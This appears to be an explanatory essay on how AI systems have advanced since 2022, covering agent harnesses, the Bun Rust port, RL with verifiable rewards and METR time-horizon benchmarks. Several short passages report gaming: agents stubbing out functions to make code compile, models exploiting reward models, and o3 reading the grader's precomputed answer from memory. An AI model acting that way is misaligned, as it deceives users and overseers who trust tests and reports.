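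After a web search, attention can copy a fact from the pages the harness has added, so the parameters needn't contain it. With code execution, the model writes a short program and the harness runs it on an isolated computer. A network multiplying 48,371 by 9,264 on its own would have to get nine digits right in sequence, while a one-line program returns 448,108,944 every time. ChatGPT's memory of a user also only adds text and leaves the parameters unchanged. The section on what present networks may lack discusses this limit.

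The product also has to choose which model answers each question, either automatically or by letting the user pick from a menu. If a small model costs a tenth as much as a large one and can handle nine questions in ten, sending it those nine cuts the average cost to 19% of the large model's. The saving depends on identifying the hard questions, and a user whose hard question goes to the small model just sees a bad answer.

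### How an agent works through a task

An agent is this arrangement run in a loop. For example, a user might report that a shop's account page crashes for new customers and ask the agent to fix it.

1. The harness sends the model this goal together with a list of tools: read a file, change a file, run a command.
2. The model writes a short plan, to reproduce the crash before changing anything, and requests a run of the tests.
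3. The harness runs them and appends the result, a division by zero in a function that computes the average order.
4. With the error now in its text, the model asks for the file. The function divides the total by the number of orders, and a new customer has none.
5. The model changes the function to return zero when there are no orders and runs the tests again. The crash is gone, but another test fails because the page should read "no orders yet".
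6. The model corrects the page, all tests pass, and it writes a summary without requesting a tool. The harness takes this as the end of the task.

The second test matters because it helps the agent correct its mistakes, which LeCun's argument about multiplying errors assumed was impossible. With a 5% chance of a mistake at each step, an agent would complete 50 steps without a mistake only 8% of the time. If tests catch nine in ten mistakes and the agent fixes those, it would finish with no uncorrected mistakes 78% of the time. How far an agent gets therefore depends on how well something outside the network can check its work.

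Long tasks can fill the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can process at once, because every file and error message takes up space. A harness can have the model summarise the older part of the context and continue from the summary, though the summary may omit a detail that matters later. It can also keep plans and findings in files, which the model rereads when needed. Another option is to give parts of the job to other copies of the model, each with an empty context window, and collect only their results.

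### Half a million lines in eleven days

A large recent project relied heavily on the last two methods. Bun is a toolkit for running programs in JavaScript, the main language of the web, and has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand, and Bun suffered from leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many memory mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used copies of Claude to move 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust between 3 and 14 May 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. He used a version of Claude Fable 5 that was not yet public.

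At roughly ten tokens a line, the old code comes to more than five million tokens, too many to fit even in a context window of a million. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. Agents then worked out how long each data field's memory must last and saved the results in a table. Any later copy of Claude could start from these two files without seeing the earlier conversation.

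He ran about 50 workflows, scripts that hand out work to many agents in a loop. In most of them, one agent wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, 64 agents ran at once. All were copies of the same model, and what each had in its context window determined its role. This differs from the systems that *Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends as a path to AGI, in which each agent specialises in a kind of task.

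Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448, but it still went wrong within two minutes, when agents sharing one folder began to undo each other's work. Later, agents told to get the code to compile replaced troublesome functions with empty ones. Each time, he changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. Once all the code existed, the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which became the agents' work queue. Two days after the first full run of Bun's own tests, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23, and on 14 May all the tests passed on all six platforms.

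The model produced 690 million tokens and received about 78 billion, 92% of which were cached text it had already processed. At Anthropic's list prices, this would cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

### What the Bun case leaves open

Some outsiders have confirmed parts of the result. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, tested both versions for a known memory leak. The old version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version's stayed near 118 megabytes through 4,096. In July Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so the new version was already running on customers' machines.

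The dispute is about how far to trust the passing tests. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and had fallen out with Bun, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why tests that missed so many bugs in the old code should be good enough for a million new lines that people had not reviewed. Sumner says he read a lot of the code himself and checked that the reviewing agents caught discrepancies. Rust's compiler also adds a check that the Zig version never had, though about 4% of the new code is in blocks where some of its guarantees don't apply.

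Kelley still has a point, because the port introduced 19 known faults, all since repaired. In one, a check contained a step the program needed. Zig ran the check in every version, but Rust drops such checks from the version users get, so the feature worked for the developers and failed for some users. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics accuse the project of adapting some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, but that doesn't rule out changes to the tests.

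The new code became the main version after eleven days, but most users couldn't rely on it yet. The first stable release came 14 weeks later, on 20 August (Bun, 2026). In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, the developer Tero Piirainen lists a series of missed dates before that release and more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. The release also contained many new features, so the port can't account for the whole delay. But writing code had become much faster than deciding which changes to accept.

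The task suited agents unusually well. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and a test suite with over a million checks worked unchanged because it was written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, rather than in Zig. Most software projects start without such a specification or test suite. Someone who wants a new product must first find out what it should do, and a compiler can't detect mistakes about that. The comparison with three engineers is an estimate by an employee of the company that sells the model, and no human team did the port for comparison. One success also doesn't show how often similar attempts fail, since companies have little reason to publish detailed accounts of abandoned ports.

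## How practice on checkable problems and longer reasoning add ability

Sumner's agents could rewrite Bun because they could run its tests and see what failed. Developers can also use such tests during training. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The ChatGPT of 2022 had learned only from text and from people's judgements of its answers, and it usually answered at once instead of working through a hard problem first. Practice on checkable problems and longer reasoning probably explain most of the lead that OpenAI's o3 had over GPT-4o.

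### One training step

DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Suppose the question is "What is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 7?" The correct answer is 735. The model answers 16 times, and the attempts differ because its tokens are drawn at random. Say four attempts end in 735 and the other twelve contain mistakes, such as leaving out 98 and getting 637.

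A program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. It then works out how far each reward $r_i$ lies from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so $A$ is 1.73 for the correct answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to $A$. In a toy model that chooses between one good route and one bad route, a step size of 0.5, far larger than in real training, would raise the good route's probability from 25% to 34%.

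If only one attempt in 16 is correct, that attempt's $A$ is 3.87, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, no score differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that question. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

The program checks only the final answer, so an attempt in which two mistakes cancel out earns the same reward as a correct derivation, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning receive a single yes or no. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between markers, but it didn't use a reward model to score the reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit reward models during long training.

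### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A transformer does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning instead of answering in 10 can use a thousand times as much computation on the problem. Later steps can also use results the model wrote down earlier. The computation used when someone runs a trained model is called inference compute.

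Another way to spend it is to try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if $p$ = 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

Repeated attempts don't help someone who can't tell which answer is right. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, 50 attempts will very probably include a correct answer, but picking one at random still succeeds only 5% of the time. Suppose a checker passes every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Just over half of the answers it passes are correct, because there are on average 19 wrong answers for each correct one. Harder problems produce more wrong answers for each correct one, so they need a stricter checker.

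Taking the most common answer from many attempts works without a checker, but only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If 5% of attempts give the right answer and 20% give the same wrong one, adding more attempts makes the wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

OpenAI's results from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, show how much a model's score can improve when it selects among its candidate programs. A version of OpenAI's o1 model generated many candidates for each problem and could submit 50. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), submitting candidates at random would have scored 156 points on average, while selecting them using tests and a learned scoring function scored 213. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, enough for a gold medal, without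 selecting among its candidates, because the contest's official grader could find the good programs.

### What o1 and DeepSeek-R1 gained

OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned from rewards alone, without example solutions. Both companies reported results on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. Every answer on the exam is a whole number from 0 to 999, so answers are easy to check.

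| Model | One attempt | With more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | |
| o1 | 74% | 83% by vote among 64, 93% by selecting from 1,000 |
| R1-Zero before training | 15.6% | |
| R1-Zero after training | 77.9% | 86.7% by vote |
| R1 | 79.8% | |

DeepSeek's figures are more informative than OpenAI's because they follow a single network through training and come with a published method. OpenAI showed that o1's accuracy rose with both more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but it removed the amounts of computation from its charts. The 77.9% for R1-Zero comes from the revised version of DeepSeek's paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. The first version reported 71.0%, a figure that still circulates, for instance in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

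R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, generating 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million answers in all. Without any instruction to reason longer, its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as it began to check its work and try alternatives. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length at step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped. But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added example conversations and a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

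All this took little computation compared with pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of the computation DeepSeek used for pretraining.

### New ability or greater reliability?

Such a large gain from so little training suggests that the model may already have had the ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after training. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

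The trained models won at one attempt, and the untrained base models overtook them once both had tens or hundreds. On a set of university-level science problems called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. An invented example with ten problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves each problem 5% of the time. Training raises this to 90% on six problems and lowers it to zero on the other four:

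| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| After training | 54% | 60% | 60% |

To check whether the base model had reached correct answers by luck, Yue and colleagues read its reasoning for the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of 25, at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid steps. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's reasoning. The researchers concluded that this kind of training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning, did widen the range.

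*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the main point. After reinforcement learning, a small model solved 29 school problems that its default answers had got wrong before. Before this training, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts.

Other recent experiments also found new solutions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems a base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but a larger number of others became unsolvable, so the total fell despite the gains. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised the total above the base model's on difficult tests. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), Tang, Cao and colleagues trained a model with a trillion parameters, which first became able to solve a wider range of problems and then became more reliable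 within that range. Researchers who stop training early or start from a small network could easily see only one of these phases.

Another explanation, from *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), is that models often train on worked solutions to the same questions before reinforcement learning begins, which leaves them little to discover. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained network, its results improved both with one attempt per question and with 32. This can't be the full explanation, because Yue and colleagues also started from purely pretrained networks in their mathematics tests.

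*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison so far, allowing up to 1,024 attempts. The results usually matched the pattern Yue's team had reported, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, training raised success from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. The researchers also sorted answers by strategy. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the base model. The base model might have used those strategies if given more attempts, so this doesn't prove that they were new.

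Their explanation is that training changes how often a model picks each strategy. The model can solve more problems when training favours a rare strategy that works, but it can no longer solve problems that need a strategy training has suppressed. This would account for both sets of results without the model learning any new strategy.

Yue's team seems to have been right about short training of small models on mathematics, but their result doesn't seem to be a general law about reinforcement learning. Whether training adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable also matters less for long tasks than the debate suggests. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish a 200-step task without an error about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training only raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model finishes without an error 13% of the time, which for a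 user is a new ability, like the one-in-a-million proof in the previous section.

Agents provide some evidence of this kind. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that, after training, did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to show what the base model could never do, but most users wouldn't pay for that many.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple questioned the value of the long reasoning in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used puzzles whose difficulty they could raise in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves. A simulator checked every move.

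On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their token limit. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about a hundred correct moves in that puzzle but failed early in a river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11. The Apple team suspected that the river-crossing puzzle was rarer in the training text.

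Alex Lawsen pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that Apple had marked models down for not solving puzzles that have no solution, namely the river crossings with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three. He also argued that the full list of moves for the largest towers didn't fit within the output limit of 64,000 tokens, and that models could write a short program that prints all the moves.

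The point about the river crossings is correct. The point about length holds for 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves and perhaps 330,000 tokens, but not for 10 disks, where models were already failing even though the 1,023 moves would fit easily. The sudden collapse is less strange than it looks, because strict scoring can produce one from a steady error rate, as it did in the arithmetic tests in the section on scale. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time solves 73% of five-disk towers, 8% of eight-disk towers and almost no ten-disk towers. This doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, which is probably the paper's most interesting finding.

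In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles. Once they left out the impossible river crossings, a model solved versions with more than 100 pairs, but it still had trouble with towers of about eight disks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues tested only how well models carry out steps, by having them look up numbers and keep a running total. With written reasoning, GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single response, while models without it failed after a few.

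Meyerson and colleagues then used a small, inexpensive model to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). Each call to the model produced one move. The software discarded malformed answers and chose each move by a vote across several calls. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model didn't have to work out how to solve the puzzle. But the result shows that these networks can follow a long procedure if something catches their mistakes along the way.

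### How much more practice can buy

Pretraining loss follows a power law, but accuracy can't exceed 100%, so Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the results of reinforcement learning:

$$R = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the success rate before training, $A$ is the ceiling, $C$ is the computation used, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount that brings half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 21%, its ceiling is 61% and $B$ is 1. It reaches 41% at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 57% with ten times as much computation and 60.6% with a hundred times as much.

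The team spent over 400,000 hours of processor time on such experiments. In the longest, a 100,000-hour run, the curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second. Developers can therefore forecast a run of this kind, much as they forecast pretraining. But calculating the network's final scores to more decimal places raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, and using a larger model also raised it. A curve that levels off may therefore reflect the limits of the training recipe more than those of reinforcement learning itself. Each ceiling also applies to only one set of problems, and a developer who stops seeing gains on those can add harder ones.

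Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), is much more pessimistic. He compared the slopes in OpenAI's charts for o1. A hundred times more inference compute raised accuracy on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would therefore take roughly 10,000 times the compute. He found similar slopes for o3.

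Developers could scale up reinforcement learning quickly at first because they started from almost nothing. If it takes 1% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, which xAI indicated it had reached with Grok 4 in 2025, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5 before cheap growth ended. After that, most gains would have to come from longer reasoning, and users would pay for the extra tokens each time they used the model.

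Epoch AI replied in February 2026, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. At the fast end of that range, a task that costs $50,000 when it first becomes possible would cost $500 two years later.

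Epoch AI also thinks the figure of 10,000 is poorly supported, since Ord read it off a few points on charts that don't label the amounts, and better training methods can steepen the curve. It agrees with Ord that new abilities often need long outputs and are expensive at first. It warns that its own estimate may be too optimistic, because small models trained on the output of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

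Researchers also disagree about what counts as a rising cost. A task that takes a person a week will use more tokens than one that takes an hour, just as it costs more in wages. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* therefore compares the AI's cost with the cost of a person doing the same task. In a separate analysis, Redwood Research found that this ratio had not risen across successive leading models. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete doubled about every three months. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord had earlier examined the same trend in task length and found moderate evidence that the hourly cost was rising.

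On costs, Epoch AI and Redwood make the stronger argument for anyone who can wait a year, while Ord's point holds for anyone who wants the newest ability now. His argument that training itself brings poor returns is harder to dismiss, because nobody outside the companies has better data. But he presented reinforcement learning as the way progress had continued after pretraining stalled, and pretraining loss has fallen steeply again since February 2026. A stronger base model needs fewer lucky attempts to start learning from reinforcement, so one kind of training doesn't have to replace the other.

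### Work without an answer key

Mathematics and programming supply checkable problems by the thousand. Most office work doesn't, and DeepSeek's intermediate versions of R1 give an early indication of how little may carry over. AlpacaEval, the second test in this table, uses a model to judge answers to everyday requests:

| Stage of training | AIME | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| After a small set of example conversations | 59.0 | 50.1 |
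| After reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| After more examples, including general ones | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| After reinforcement learning that added preference rewards | 79.8 | 87.6 |

Practice on checkable problems helped much more in mathematics than on everyday requests, and the score on ArenaHard, a test of similar requests, fell slightly at that stage. The big improvement came when DeepSeek rewarded answers that a model of people's preferences scored highly. That improvement is probably overstated, because DeepSeek built the reward using ArenaHard's prompt format. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer led the model to exploit them.

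Cheng and colleagues tested carry-over more directly in 2026 by training a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tests of knowledge, planning and general ability, one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but brought no general gain elsewhere. Their account of strategies would explain this, since a model that has learned to prefer algebra to exhaustive search will do better on some new tasks and worse on those that need the search. The models had 12 and 14 billion parameters and this training lasted only 200 steps, so the results may not hold for the largest systems, which practise on a much wider mix of tasks.

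The best-known products are similarly uneven. In 2024, people who compared o1-preview with GPT-4o strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis and mathematics, but not for some kinds of writing. People also complained later about GPT-5.2's prose.

Nearly all the tests in the Cheng study have a right answer, even those outside mathematics, so they give little evidence about whether practice improves a legal strategy or a novel. Developers can widen the range of checkable work, and Epoch AI notes that much of the effort since o3 has gone into new domains. One example is finding documents, where a program can compare an agent's results with a known list. A business plan is harder to check because its success may take years to become clear and depends partly on luck. A developer couldn't collect anything like the 5.3 million quick verdicts that trained R1-Zero.

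## How much more capable the systems have become since 2022

No single exam works well for comparing the ChatGPT of 2022 with today's systems. Today's systems get nearly full marks on most tests from 2022, and the old model would get almost nothing right on a test hard enough to show differences between current ones. METR avoids this problem by measuring tasks by how long they take a skilled person, which puts two-second and two-day tasks on the same scale.

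### Measuring models by the length of a task

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR hires specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them at work. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. Each AI agent then tries every task several times, a program checks the results, and METR fits a curve to them. One way to write it is

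$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, and $b$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The number $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR first tested GPT-5, the 50% horizon was 137 minutes but the 80% horizon was only 25, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted. These two points give a $b$ of about 0.81, and the rest of the curve follows:

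| Time a person needs | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 137 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The first row is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones would distort the result.

A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently on some tasks of about that length and fail consistently on others. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

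METR's 50% horizons have grown like this:

| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Best models at ChatGPT's launch | late 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
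| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first figure comes from AI Directory and is the least certain. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, which raised GPT-5's figure from 137 minutes to 214. It did not retest GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, because that model would have needed different software to use tools. The figure for Opus 4.6 appears in *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

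From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview the horizon grew at least 270-fold in three years, or one doubling every four and a half months. METR's own estimates of the pace, all from January 2026, depend heavily on the starting date:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Extended for two years, the slowest trend gives 13-fold growth and the fastest nearly 300-fold. The fastest also rests on the fewest models.

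### How far to trust the horizons

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, a small change compared with their growth. The human times are a bigger problem, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the others. The 320-minute estimate for Opus 4.5 had a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. METR warns that it cannot measure reliably above 16 hours because it has too few long tasks that the best models still fail, so the Mythos figure is a lower bound.

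ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's time horizons to include uncertainty in the human completion times. An error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the growth rate. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because the times for those tasks would then be too short.

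METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. The statistician William Fithian dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Most of the doublings between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fall within the 2-to-30-minute range, and the later ones fall beyond it. His finding therefore makes progress up to early 2025 look less impressive and progress since then look more impressive.

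On 20 November, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its measurements (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

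### An index made of many tests

Nearly all the tasks used to measure the time horizon involve software. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index draws on dozens of tests, including science and mathematics, and doesn't require data on how long people take to complete them. Its statistical model assigns each test a difficulty and each AI model an ability, chosen so that the gap between the two predicts the AI model's score as closely as possible. The index can compare two AI models that took different tests if other models took both tests.

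On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scores 125.8, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. Scores shift slightly between editions (o1 has 142.3 in one and 142.7 in a later one). Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so the zero point is arbitrary and the scores don't show that Astra is a third better than GPT-4. Differences between scores are more informative than ratios. The best score rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra.

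Newer figures fit this. Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), citing a METR investigation, reports that Anthropic's internal version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR cautions that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

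Because METR can't measure far above 16 hours, some people use the index instead. Among the models METR tested, a gain of about five points on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. The 17-point gain from GPT-5 to Astra would therefore correspond to three or four doublings, but only if the relation holds for models that METR's tasks can no longer distinguish.

### Research mathematics and expert questions

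FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist weeks. When Epoch AI released it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the set exhausted.

The two scores come from different versions of Tier 4. It began with 50 problems, and in June 2026 Epoch AI replaced them with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% would have been about 9% of the sound problems, so the errors can't explain much of the rise. A more serious concern is that OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, although Epoch AI withheld some.

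Unsolved problems avoid this concern because they have no known answers to leak. Zvi says in passing in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He adds that Anthropic has cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If mathematicians confirm that the code states the conjecture correctly, the proof would be stronger evidence of ability than any benchmark score, though it wouldn't show how much of the work Alpoge did.

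Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published in January 2025, has about 2,500 questions from specialists in more than a hundred subjects. GPT-4o answered about 3% correctly and o1 about 9%. In November 2025, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools. The early scores were low partly because the organisers accepted only questions that the leading models of the time had failed. FutureHouse, a research organisation, found in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the exam's own answers to the text-only biology and chemistry questions.

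### Broken questions, leaks and cheating

SWE-bench Verified, a popular test that has accumulated faults, contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. To solve one, a model has to change the code so that it passes the project's tests. GPT-4o solved 33% in August 2024, and the best models reached about 80% by the end of 2025.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that fixed every fault correctly but failed the tests on all 82 would score about 84%. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A score well above 84% may therefore reflect memorized details of the official solutions that are missing from the problem descriptions. OpenAI concluded that the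 benchmark no longer measured coding ability, and Epoch AI rated it as flawed in September.

A code change that passes its tests may still be unacceptable. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months*, human maintainers rejected half of the SWE-bench changes that passed, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. METR also found that agents succeed much less often when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

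Models also cheat on evaluations. METR reported in 2025 that when o3 was asked to make a program faster, it searched the computer's memory for the answer the grading program had already calculated, then returned that answer. METR now uses software and human reviewers to screen every evaluation for such tricks. This probably removes the crude cases, but screening gets harder as models improve. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. He says the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges the request, and that most users' feedback has been negative.

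The software used to run a model also affects its results. When METR ran the same tasks on two sets of evaluation software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 minutes on one to 164 on the other, while GPT-4o dropped from 9 to 6. Some of this is chance. Among other problems, Kearns notes that paraphrasing questions or changing the names in arithmetic problems can shift scores drastically, and that some companies publish only their better results on a public leaderboard.

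These faults make a lead of two or three points between rival models nearly meaningless, but they are much too small to explain a rise from 30 seconds to 16 hours, or from 5% to 97.6%. So on well-specified tasks with checkable answers, the ChatGPT of 2022 could do only a small part of what current systems can.

### How the models do on real tasks

OpenAI has published success rates for coding agents on its own staff's research work, sorted by the time a person would need. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the first two rows of this table:

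| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
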